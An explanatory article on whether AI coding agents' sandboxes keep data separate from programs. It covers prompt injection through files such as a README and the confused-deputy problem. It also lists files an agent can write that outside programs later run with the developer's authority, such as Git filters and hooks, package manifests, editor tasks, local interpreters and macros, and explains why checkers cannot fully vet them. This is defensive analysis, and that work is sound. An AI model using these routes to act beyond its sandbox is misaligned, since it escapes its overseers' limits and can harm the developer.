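# Files that run code: can an AI agent's sandbox keep data separate from programs?

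## How files run code and what an agent sandbox confines

An AI coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that the model can read and write files and run commands on somebody's computer. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can sometimes steer them, so developers often confine an agent's commands to a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network a process can reach. Usually the agent can still write to the workspace, the folder that holds the project it is working on. Other programs read the workspace too, and some of them start further programs because of what they find there, even in files that most people would call data.

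### One file, two readers

Git, the program most developers use to record the history of a project, keeps its settings in a plain text file. One of the settings names a text editor. When a developer records a change and needs to write a message describing it, Git starts the program named in that setting. This is an ordinary feature for people who dislike the default editor, and they need to change the line only once.

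If the developer opens the same settings file in a text editor, the editor only displays the line. When Git reads the same bytes, it launches a program. Whether the line is data or an instruction therefore depends on how the program reading it uses it, and unlike the file's length, it can't be determined from the file alone.

This is easy to miss because people sort files into documents, settings and programs, and the sorting mostly works. Most files have one usual program that reads them, and people know which it is. The sorting fails when a second program reads the same file.

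In the broad sense used here, an interpreter is any program that takes actions determined by the content of a file it reads, even if no one calls that file a program. Python is an interpreter in the everyday sense, but Git also qualifies when it reads its settings. Taken strictly, the definition covers nearly every program, since even a text editor draws different shapes for different bytes. Programs differ in how much the content can control. A changed byte can make the editor draw a different letter, while a changed line in Git's settings can make Git start a different program.

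A hidden interpreter is an interpreter for a file that the file's writer, reviewer or guard treats as passive data. Whether it counts as hidden depends on the person. Git is a hidden interpreter for a reviewer who skips the settings file to get to the source code, but not for a developer who knows about the editor setting. Build tools, code editors and office programs provide many more examples.

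### How text reaches an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex follows. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or issues a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the turn ends.

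So the model never reads or writes the disk directly. It produces text, the harness acts on that text, and any information about the project comes back to the model as more text. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the introductory file that most projects have. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness adds the contents to the prompt a few items below the user's request. They stay there because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex also carries the history into later turns, until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with something shorter.

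The user may have written that README, or a stranger may have, in a project the user recently downloaded. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The prompt carries labels that could help a model tell the difference. Codex marks the output of a tool as tool output, and Bolin lists four message roles in descending order of priority (system, developer, user and assistant). But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give a message. Nothing in the loop stops the model from obeying a sentence in a README the way an operating system stops a process from opening a forbidden file.

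OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, warns that prompt injection can lead the agent to fetch and follow untrusted instructions. By default, Codex takes web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to content newly added to live pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers lighter and cheaper models more prone to mistakes and more vulnerable to deliberate injection.

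An agent is also an interpreter by the definition above, because it takes actions determined by the content of files it reads. It is a hidden interpreter to anyone who thinks of a README as documentation.

### What a local sandbox does

When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users there had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access and approve nothing. Wiesen calls both options subpar in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Willison observes that people who are constantly asked for approval soon approve everything by instinct.

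Alternatively, another model can approve the agent's actions. Codex and Claude Code both offer a version of this, and Willison thinks the checks appear to work well. But they still rely on a model judging each action correctly. The main argument for a sandbox is that it does not. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they still apply if injected text has already taken control of the model.

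Codex normally has all the permissions of the person who started it. When the model issues a command, the operating system launches it with fewer permissions, and every process the command starts inherits the same restrictions. Without this inheritance, any command could escape the restrictions by starting another process. A command to run a project's tests, for example, may start a test runner, which starts a compiler, which starts several helper processes.

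OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes for Codex:

- In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or to run commands.
- In workspace-write mode, the default for local work, it can read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine commands there.
- In danger-full-access mode, it runs with no sandbox restrictions on files or network.

According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere on the machine but can write only in the workspace, which includes temporary folders as well as the project. It has no internet access unless the user grants it. The agent's commands may therefore be able to read a private key in the user's home folder, but without internet access they cannot send it to a server. Users who want tighter limits can forbid reads of particular files. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a newer scheme, still in beta, in which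 a named profile marks each path as readable, writable or denied and lists the internet domains that commands may contact. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same two kinds of limit, on the filesystem and on the network, across macOS, Linux and Windows.

OpenAI separates Codex's sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from its approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. Under the on-request policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under the untrusted policy, it asks before running any command that is not on a trusted list. Under the never policy, it does not ask at all, though it can still be confined to a tight sandbox. OpenAI reserves the term "full access" for running with no sandbox and no approval requests.

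The enforcement mechanism depends on the operating system. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts a command according to a written policy. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, bubblewrap starts a command in a new, empty view of the filesystem, and the caller then adds whatever the command should see. Bubblewrap can also give the command a separate network. Codex combines it with seccomp, a Linux facility that filters the requests a process may make to the kernel.

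Windows had nothing as convenient, and the first prototype of a substitute that Wiesen describes could enforce limits on file writes but not on network access. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox, and Windows allowed a write only if both the real user and that identity had permission. Blocking network access properly required firewall rules, which generally need an administrator's consent, and the prototype was meant to work without that. Instead, it changed the settings that networking tools conventionally consult, so that tools that followed them would fail to connect. Programs that did not consult those settings, including plenty of harmless software, could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The replacement asks for administrator rights once, at setup. It runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from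 the account meant for offline work.

Anyone judging a sandbox can check whether the system blocks each forbidden action or relies on the program to comply. On macOS, OpenAI's Codex will not run a command if the system's own sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy.

Some products put the whole agent inside the sandbox. Willison describes three prototypes that keep the agent outside and send only its commands in, so that the agent cannot alter itself or its immediate surroundings and the boundary is easier to audit. Codex on a developer's own machine similarly limits the commands it starts, though some tools that users add run outside those limits.

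### The confused deputy

A program can obey every access rule on a system and still do harm on behalf of someone who had no right to do it. Hardy (1988) gives the standard account of how this happens in *The Confused Deputy*, using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in the same directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user presumably had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating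 system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

It is hard to say what was at fault. Hardy says the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody granted the licence. The obvious fixes have problems too. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Meanwhile, the system's general rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

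Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, even if they knew its name.

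A confused deputy is a program that acts on instructions from a party with less authority than it has. An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy because it holds some of its user's authority and acts on a stranger's text. A sandbox limits the damage by reducing the authority of the agent's own commands, but it doesn't reduce the authority of other programs on the machine.

### What crosses the boundary

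An outside reader is a program that runs outside the agent's sandbox and reads files the agent can write. The developer's code editor is usually one, and so is Git when the developer runs it from an ordinary terminal. If an outside reader is also an interpreter, the problem in Hardy's story can recur, because a file the agent wrote determines the action and the reader carries it out with the developer's authority. Naming a program in a settings file is much like naming the billing file at Tymshare, in that the name carries no permission and the program that reads it supplies its own. The agent's case is worse because the Tymshare user had to run the compiler, whereas the agent does not have to run anything outside its sandbox. Sooner or later the developer will open the project and start the reader.

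Stronger isolation does not remove the problem. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that isolates far more thoroughly, but rejected it partly because Codex has to work on the user's own copy of the project with the user's own tools. Willison's prototypes do run commands inside a Linux virtual machine, but they leave two ways out, a filtered internet connection and the folders the user chooses to share. The shared folders have to stay because the user gets the finished work through them.

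Approval does little here either. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing model, but OpenAI states that the model reviews only actions that already need approval, and that actions inside the sandbox go ahead without this step. Writing a file in the workspace normally needs no approval, though Codex keeps a few paths there read-only, including Git's own folder. For other files, OpenAI advises users to be careful with any change to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files, because another program or person may later run them outside the sandbox.

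The sandbox has not necessarily failed when something the agent wrote runs outside it. Developers ask agents for source code in order to run it, and when they knowingly run it outside the sandbox, they choose to give it their own authority. The cases that need finding are those where nobody thought of the file as something that runs. It also doesn't matter if whatever reads the file acts on it with the same limits as the agent, because the agent gains nothing. What counts as a gain depends on the mode. An agent with full access has nothing left to gain, but in the default mode, a write outside the workspace or a connection to the internet would be a gain. Judging the sandbox for a given product and setting therefore means asking whether anything the agent writes can cause an action outside the sandbox that the agent itself could not take.

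## List the programs that read the agent's files

The first step in judging a sandbox is to list the programs that read the files the agent writes. For each program, it matters which file it reads, what event makes it act on the file, whose authority it has at that moment, and whether somebody reviewing the agent's changes would see the file.

Reviewers usually work from a diff, which lists the lines that differ from the version Git last recorded. A plain diff covers only the files that Git tracks. It omits Git's own folder, which holds the project's history and local settings. It also omits new files until the developer adds them to Git, and any files the project has told Git to ignore, which usually include downloaded packages.

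Docker's *Workspace trust*, a page of advice for people who run agents in Docker's sandboxes, lists files that can run code during ordinary work, such as recording a change, building the project or opening it in an editor. It names Git hooks, build files, editor settings and the configuration of continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests a project on a server when someone uploads a change. The page doesn't explain how each of these runs code, and the differences matter when deciding what an agent may write.

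### Git content filters

Git keeps a project's files both in its database and in the working folder where the developer edits them. A content filter is a command that Git runs on a file as the file moves between the two. Git's manual page on attributes gives the example of a filter that tidies the indentation of C source code each time a developer records a change. Other filters might decrypt a file as it leaves the database, or replace a short reference with a large file stored on another server.

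Setting up a filter takes two files. The attributes file is a text file in the project that assigns filters to paths by name. For example, it might assign a filter called "indent" to every C file. The command that "indent" runs is in Git's settings, normally in the local settings file inside Git's own folder. When somebody clones the project (downloads it and its history through Git), Git copies the attributes file but not the local settings file.

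A stranger who publishes a project can therefore ask for the "indent" filter but can't choose which program it runs on anyone else's computer. If the person who clones the project hasn't defined "indent", Git by default passes the content through unchanged and reports no error. Git's developers intended most filters as conveniences and expect a project to remain usable without them.

Git runs filters when someone adds or commits changes, merges branches or switches between them. A filter has the same permissions as whoever ran Git, so it runs inside the sandbox if the agent started Git and outside it if the developer did.

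A diff shows changes to the attributes file but not to the local settings, so a reviewer may see a filter's name without seeing the commands it runs. Git also reads attributes from a file in its own folder. These override the project's attributes and don't appear in any diff.

An agent that can write both the attributes file and the settings can define a filter and choose which files it applies to. If it can write only the attributes file, it can still choose which files pass through filters the developer has already defined. Many developers have at least one, because Git LFS, a popular tool for large files, usually installs its filter for the user's whole account. This is a much smaller worry because the developer chose the program, but the program may receive content the developer never meant to give it.

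### Hooks in Git and in agents

A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a fixed point in its work. One Git hook might check the style of the code before Git records a change, and block the change if the check fails. Another might set up the working folder after the developer switches branches. According to Git's handbook, these hooks are executable files in a subfolder of Git's own folder, and Git runs any that have the right name. A new project comes with sample hooks, which do nothing until someone renames them. Cloning a project does not copy the hooks on a developer's machine, so the handbook recommends server-side hooks for teams that want to enforce a policy.

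Since April 2026, a hook can be either a file in that folder or an entry in Git's settings that names an event and a command, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). The entry can apply to the whole machine, one user or one project, and several hooks can respond to the same event. According to Git's manual, one command can also serve several events and many projects. Git still runs hook files, after the hooks in its settings.

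With the new arrangement, people don't have to copy the same script into every project, but an inventory that covers only the hooks folder is now out of date. Git 2.54 makes the check easier because it can list the hooks for an event and the level of settings each one came from.

Some teams share their Git hooks by keeping them in a project folder and changing a Git setting to point to it. Each developer has to change the setting, because Git doesn't copy it with the project. The scripts are ordinary project files, so changes to them appear in a diff, but an agent can edit them even if the sandbox protects Git's own folder. Hooks in the default folder never appear in a diff, and Docker tells users to check them separately. Hooks in either folder run with the permissions of the person who ran Git.

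Agents have hooks too. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes them as users' own commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the agent's loop, whether or not the model would have run them. A developer might use one to format the code after every edit. YUL itself uses a hook to stop an agent from adding an outdated package to a project and to report the current version to the model.

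Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events that can trigger a hook in Claude Code, including the start of a session and the points before and after a tool call. Claude Code reads hooks from settings files in the user's home folder and in the project, among other places. A project can have a team settings file, which the team can commit to Git so that everyone who clones the project gets it. It can also have a personal settings file, which Claude Code sets Git to ignore when it saves a setting there. A diff therefore shows changes to the team's file but usually not to the personal one.

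Cloning a repository does not copy Git's hooks, but it does copy any hooks that a team has committed for Claude Code. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run these hooks until the user accepts a trust prompt, but in a scripted session it treats the folder as trusted.

Anthropic warns that command hooks run with the user's full permissions. So even if a sandbox confines every command the model issues, the software that runs the model can still read the agent's files from outside the sandbox. People may leave this software off the list because they think of it as being inside.

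### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Word, Excel and similar programs let people record or write macros to automate repetitive work, such as filling in the date and number on an invoice. Some macros run when the user clicks a button, and others run when the document opens so that they can set up a template before anyone types.

Until the mid-1990s, most people who worried about viruses had programs and floppy disks in mind. In 1995 a virus called Concept spread through Word documents. When someone opened an infected document, a macro copied itself into the template that Word loads at startup, and from there into documents the person saved later. Concept did little else, and a remark in its code suggested that it was written only to prove a point. Laroux did much the same with Excel workbooks in 1996. In March 1999, Melissa used a Word macro to mail an infected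 document to the first fifty entries in the victim's address book, and some large companies shut down their mail systems to contain it.

Word was working as designed in all of this. Its macros had all the user's authority, but most users didn't realize that Word was an interpreter. They thought of documents as things to read, so they exchanged them far more freely than they exchanged programs.

Microsoft added a warning about macros to Word 97 and support for signed macros to Office 2000. Office 2007 introduced a separate file extension for documents that may contain macros, and in 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet.

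An agent can produce a spreadsheet about as easily as it produces source code, and the user will probably open it in an office program outside the sandbox. Spreadsheets are harder to review than source code because office files are compressed archives. Unless someone has set up a converter, a diff shows only that the file has changed.

### Build scripts and package installation

Build tools turn source code into a finished program. Make, one of the oldest, reads a file that lists what to build and the commands that build it. A developer who runs Make knows that it will run commands, but reviewers may still give the build file less attention than the source code. The attackers behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression library xz used build files to help insert it.

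A package manager reads a project's manifest, which lists the packages of other people's code that the project depends on, and downloads them from a public registry. A manifest for npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, can also contain named scripts for jobs such as testing, and scripts that npm runs during installation, for example to compile a component for the user's processor. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, compiles and runs a package's build script before it compiles the package. Python's pip may run a package's build code when it installs from source.

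Installing a package can run its code before the developer uses it. For most of its history, npm ran the install scripts of all packages by default. Since 2025, pnpm, a rival package manager, has run a dependency's install scripts only if the developer approves the package.

These scripts run with the permissions of whoever starts the build or installation. On a CI server, they run under the server's account, which may hold the passwords for publishing the software even when the developer's laptop doesn't. An upload starts them there, and the developer might not think of uploading as running anything.

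Changes to the manifest and the CI configuration appear in a diff, but changes to the packages usually don't, because most projects configure Git to ignore the folder that holds them. One new line in a manifest can bring in thousands of files that nobody on the project has read.

The package manager may also run when nobody has asked to install anything. According to Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust*, the company's vulnerability scanner may start package managers such as pip, Gradle or npm to find a project's dependencies, which can run malicious code if the project has malicious configuration. Snyk's extension for the code editor asks the user to trust the folder before the first scan. Someone making an inventory could easily list a security scanner as a program that only reads files.

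### Editor tasks and language runtimes

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, can run tasks, which are named jobs such as compiling or testing the project. Developers define them in a file in the project's editor folder. Microsoft's *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks* explains that tasks are meant to let developers use command-line tools without leaving the editor.

A VS Code task normally runs when the developer picks it from a menu. It can also be set to run whenever someone opens the folder, but VS Code leaves this off by default, prompts the user once per project, and never does it in a folder the user has not trusted. VS Code also detects tasks automatically from the files of npm and three other build tools, so at least two programs read a package manifest, the package manager and the editor.

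The editor folder also holds project settings. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* notes that some of them contain paths to programs, such as a linter, which checks source code for likely mistakes. For example, a setting in VS Code's built-in PHP support names the program that checks PHP files. Task definitions and project settings are normally tracked with the rest of the project, so everyone who clones it receives them, and changes to them appear in a diff.

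Even opening a terminal in the editor can run code from the project, because some shells load settings from the folder they start in. For this reason, VS Code blocks the terminal in folders the user has not trusted. The shell therefore belongs on the list as its own entry.

Language runtimes are harder to notice. An editor extension for Python needs a Python interpreter to offer useful help, and many projects keep one in a project folder so they can have their own version and packages. The extension looks for such folders when the developer opens the project, and it may run the interpreter it finds to check the version. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* says that a language extension may execute code from the open project to do its job.

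Discovery saves developers from configuring a path by hand, and few would give it up. For a reviewer, though, it is the worst case for trigger, authority and visibility, because it happens without a request, the extension has the developer's authority, and Git usually ignores the folder that holds the interpreter, so a diff doesn't show what changed there.

### The expected author

All these designs depend on an assumption about who writes the file. Stolee (2022), a Git developer, gave the clearest statement of Git's assumption in *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, a message to Git's other developers that set out two views of what Git should protect against. On the first view, Git must withstand a hostile machine across a network, but it can expect trusted people to have created whatever is on the local disk. On the second, users expect a Git command to be as safe as a text editor, and Git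 should protect them even from a malicious project that is already on the disk. Stolee thought Git plainly had to defend itself over the network, but left open how much responsibility it should take for what is on the disk and expected to settle that case by case.

The attributes in a cloned Git repository can name a filter, but only the developer's local settings can define what it runs. This separation works well against a hostile machine serving the repository.

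Copying a project from a zip archive or a shared drive breaks the separation between data and programs, because the copy includes Git's own folder, whose settings and hooks can contain commands that Git will run. According to the security notes in Git's main manual, it is generally safe to clone an untrusted project and look through its history, but not to run Git commands in a project whose Git folder came from an untrusted source. Git refuses by default to work in a project that another user owns, but this check doesn't catch an unpacked archive, because its files belong to the person who unpacked them.

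An agent doesn't need an archive, because it works in the developer's own copy after the clone. If its sandbox lets it write to Git's folder, it can change local settings and install hooks, which the project's original author could not do through a clone. Docker advises users to treat the files an agent has changed like a pull request, which is a proposed change, from an untrusted contributor. This is good advice for tracked files, but it understates what some agents can do, because a pull request arrives through Git and can't change local settings or add anything to the hooks folder.

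Build tools are designed for a developer who runs them on purpose and could have read the build file first. Stolee relies on this to argue that Git isn't responsible for an attack through freshly cloned build files, because the developer had ample opportunity to check them. The argument still has some force when an agent wrote the build file, but the developer now has to check the file after every session, and reading it carefully once on the day of the clone is not enough.

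Editors and office programs rely more on knowing who wrote a file. The designers of Word's macros expected documents to come from the user or colleagues. Microsoft says VS Code users can trust a project's folder if they trust the project's authors and maintainers. VS Code disables its own agents in untrusted folders, so the user has already trusted the folder before such an agent writes anything there. A team that shares Claude Code hooks also expects its own members to have written them.

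Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, argue that agents break the assumption that people write project configuration and review it in the usual way. There is good evidence that agents write these files. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning dependencies or manifests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, added the expected dependency in 146 of 180 runs, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 139 of 180. The tasks covered six systems for managing dependencies, including GitHub's CI service. In the CI tasks, both agents wrote the dependency into the configuration in all 30 runs. These were routine edits, with no attacker involved. A sandbox that stopped agents from writing such files would stop them from doing much of their job.

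The part about review is less convincing, because people never reviewed many of these files. A diff leaves out local settings, hooks and the project's own interpreter. This was reasonable when only the machine's owner wrote them, because owners had little reason to check their own settings for signs of attack.

### Counting the pairs

Once the readers are on a list, the test becomes a question of reachability, meaning which authority the agent can reach by way of a file. It involves three sets: the files the agent can write, the programs that read them, and the authority those programs hold. A file *f* and a program *p* need a control between them if three conditions hold:

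- The agent can write *f*.
- The content of *f* can make *p* take some action *a*.
- The agent could not take action *a* itself.

A control is anything that makes one of the conditions false or intercepts the file before the program reads it. A pair that needs a control is not necessarily a flaw, since the product may already have that control.

The set of writable files can include files the agent can't write to directly. For example, a setup program outside the sandbox may copy scripts from the project into Git's hooks folder. Even if the agent can't write to that folder, it can change the original scripts, so the copies belong in the set too. Whoever makes the list has to keep adding such files until no program on the list produces another.

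For example, suppose the treasurer of a sports club is using an agent to build a small web page for the club's accounts. Besides source code, the project has eight relevant files, and for now the agent can write to all of them. Six programs read these files. Five run outside the sandbox with the treasurer's authority: Git, the code editor with its extensions, the package manager, the spreadsheet program and the agent's harness. The commands that the agent runs inside the sandbox count together as the sixth. The treasurer has accepted every trust prompt and has a Git filter for large files.

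In the table, "runs" means the file's content can make the program run code or start another program, or determine which files such a program works on. "Reads" means the program only stores, displays or extracts the content. Git counts as one reader whether the treasurer or the editor starts it.

| File | In a diff? | Git | Editor | Package manager | Spreadsheet program | Agent's harness | Sandboxed commands |
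|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | Yes | reads | reads | – | – | – | reads |
| Git attributes file | Yes | runs | reads | – | – | – | runs |
| Git local settings | No | runs | reads | – | – | – | runs |
| Package manifest | Yes | reads | runs | runs | – | – | runs |
| Team's agent settings, with hooks | Yes | reads | reads | – | – | runs | reads |
| Editor task file | Yes | reads | runs | – | – | – | reads |
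| Project's Python interpreter | No | – | runs | – | – | – | runs |
| Spreadsheet with macros | Only that it changed | reads | – | – | runs | – | reads |

The table has 48 pairs of a file and a program. In 23 of them the program does not read the file, in 13 it only reads it, and the other 12 are marked "runs". Four of those 12 are in the last column, where the agent gains nothing because the code runs under the agent's own limits. The other eight need a control.

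None of the eight involves the README. A prompt injection in the README can steer the model, but the model would have to write one of the other seven files to get anything past the sandbox.

Five of the eight pairs involve files whose changed lines appear in a diff, so a careful reviewer who knew what each line did could catch a problem in them. In the pairs involving Git's local settings and the Python interpreter, the change would not appear in a diff at all. For the spreadsheet, the diff would show only that the file had changed.

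A control on a file or program covers the pairs in its row or column of the table. Making Git's folder read-only, as Codex does by default, removes the local settings from the table and leaves seven pairs. Protecting the manifest would remove two pairs, but the agent could no longer add a dependency. Confining the editor and its extensions as tightly as the agent is confined would remove three.

Looking only for programs that run code misses a few cases. For example, a publishing tool that uploads every file named in a list doesn't run code from the list, but it could send a private file to a public server. If the agent has no internet access, the list and the tool that reads it need a control as well.

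The count also depends on what other tools the treasurer uses. A scanner like Snyk's would leave the count at eight because it starts the same package manager, but the package manager could then run when the treasurer had only asked for a security check. Connecting the project to a CI service would add a column, because the service installs the packages on its own server with its own passwords. The manifest would then have a third outside reader that runs code, and the treasurer would have nine pairs to control, although none of the eight files had changed.

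## Decide which files can be checked before use

In the treasurer's project, eight pairs of a file and a program need a control. One option is to check each file and let the program read it only if the check finds it harmless. Such a check can be complete for some files, but no amount of work can make it complete for others, and a sandbox that relies on an incomplete check protects less than it appears to.

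Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of computer security that helps identify which files can be checked before use. LangSec (2026), the call for papers of its annual workshop, starts from the claim that any software that processes inputs is an interpreter and its inputs are its programs. On this view, checking an input is much like checking a program. The difficulty depends on what the inputs can express.

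### Recognise the whole input first

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) gave the founding argument in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. Programmers make assumptions about the input their code will receive, and attackers look for input that breaks them. The remedy is to write those assumptions down as a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid input and nothing else. The valid inputs form a language, which in mathematics means a set of strings.

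A recogniser is a program that checks whether an input is valid, meaning that it belongs to a defined language, before the input is used. It must accept only valid inputs (soundness), accept every valid input (completeness) and always finish. Computability theorists call such a program a decider, and use "recogniser" for a weaker machine that may run forever on an invalid input.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 paper by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, turned the argument into rules for programmers. Programmers should define the acceptable input with a grammar, keep the grammar as simple as the job allows, and validate the whole input before any other code touches it. Many programs instead scatter the checks through the code that does the work, which the paper calls shotgun parsing. If a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the input. The paper also advises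 against repairing bad input. A program that drops an illegal line and carries on behaves in a way its specification doesn't describe, and attackers like to exploit that behaviour.

To estimate how much their rules would help, Momot and colleagues read the reports on 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimated that the rules would have prevented 35 of them, including 13 cases of shotgun parsing and 11 in which the library processed input it should have rejected. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography or the timing of parallel operations. The figure of 35 is rough because it rests on the judgement of people who advocate the rules, but it still supports taking input handling more seriously.

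### A settings format in three versions

Suppose a small program builds the treasurer's web page and takes its settings from a file. At first the file has three lines, always in the same order, and each allows only the values listed here:

```
theme:     light, dark
currency:  pound, euro, dollar
rows:      10, 25, 50, 100
```

There are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 valid files, so a recogniser could store a list of them. A programmer would more likely use a regular expression, a compact pattern for text. The languages that regular expressions describe are called regular languages. A finite automaton can recognise any regular language by reading one character at a time and storing only its current state, one of a fixed number.

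This format allows only 24 valid files, so the treasurer could also build the page from each one and look at every result. The treasurer can therefore fully check both its syntax and its effect.

Now suppose the file can also describe a menu, in which any item may have a menu of its own:

```
menu  →  ( items )
items →  item  |  item items
item  →  name  |  name menu
name  →  1 to 20 letters or digits
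```

One valid menu is `(home accounts (2025 2026) contact)`. A finite automaton can't recognise the language of valid menus, because it can't count any number of open brackets. If it has *k* states and reads the beginnings of *k* + 1 menus, each nested one level deeper than the last, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. Those two need different numbers of closing brackets, but the automaton will accept both or reject both when the same ending follows, so it gets at least one wrong.

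A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack. It adds a mark for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and accepts the menu if it removes the last mark exactly when the menu ends. For the menu above, the stack holds one mark, then two, then one, then none. The languages that pushdown automata recognise are called context-free. Recognising JSON, the nested text format that npm manifests use, requires a pushdown automaton.

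The menu format has infinitely many valid files, so nobody can test them all, but we can still reason about them because each consists only of names and brackets. If the code that handles a name only writes it on the page, and the code that handles a bracket only starts or ends a list, then a valid menu can only draw a menu. A very deeply nested menu might exhaust the computer's memory, but a limit of, for example, five levels would prevent that and make the language regular again.

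Finally, suppose the page builder gains a setting called `formatter`. Its value is a program name of 1 to 20 lower-case letters, and the page builder runs that program to tidy the finished page.

The syntax of this setting is simpler than the menu's. A regular expression describes it, and a recogniser gives the right answer on every file almost instantly. The recogniser accepts a settings file that names a formatter called `neat`, but the same bytes can refer to different programs. On the treasurer's laptop, `neat` may be a program that fixes indentation, and a week later it may be a script that the agent wrote. Somebody else's laptop may have no such program.

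The effect *E*(*f*, *m*) therefore depends on both the file *f* and the state *m* of the machine, which includes the program that the name resolves to and whatever that program reads. If the effect can change while *f* stays the same, no function of *f* alone can compute it. A checker that reads only the settings file lacks the information to determine the effect, even with a better grammar.

Sassaman and colleagues allow for this by requiring two things of a valid input. It must fit the grammar, and it must then cause a valid change of state in the program that acts on it. A parser checks only the first requirement. We could easily check the second for the menu by reading a little of the page builder's code, but for the formatter the check would have to cover every program that might be on the machine under that name.

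The complexity of a format's syntax is a poor guide to its danger. The menu needs a stronger recogniser than the formatter setting, but the menu can do far less. Momot and colleagues likewise describe complex syntax and excessive computing power in the input's meaning as related but distinct problems.

### Why no check covers every program

A more thorough checker could also read the named program and copy the machine's state. It would then have the missing information, but it would have to determine what an arbitrary program will do.

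A programming language is Turing-complete if programs in it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Python is Turing-complete, and so are the languages of most build scripts and office macros. Python checks a program's syntax before running it and always reaches an answer, but predicting what the program will do is much harder.

By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavior, if some programs have that behavior and others lack it.

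No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. If one could, someone could take any program *P* and build a new program that first runs *P* in a simulation, where it can't touch the real files, and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes them if and only if *P* finishes, so checking the new program would reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell this for every program, because a program could run the algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted.

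Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program through all its possible states. Momot and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it of little practical use. Even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

The table compares the main classes of language. They make up the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky described in the 1950s.

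| Class of language | Machine needed to recognise it | Can an algorithm always tell whether an input is valid? | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Pushdown automaton that never has to guess | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free in general | Pushdown automaton that may guess | Yes | No |
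| Context-sensitive | Machine whose memory grows with the input | Yes, but it may take impractically long | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine, with unlimited memory | No | No |

Momot and colleagues advise designers to stay in the first two rows. The last column shows their main reason, which is that a check does little good if the program that then uses the file reads a different language. The syntax of nearly every file in the treasurer's project could meet this advice, but that wouldn't solve the formatter problem.

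Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless, or building a checker that sometimes gives up. A cautious checker can reject every program it can't verify, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Type checkers in compilers also refuse some programs that would have run correctly, and developers accept this. Sassaman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that undecidable problems have no "80/20" engineering solution. Their argument is much stronger against a scanner that tries to sort arbitrary scripts into harmful and harmless ones, because an attacker can keep rewriting a script until the scanner gets it wrong.

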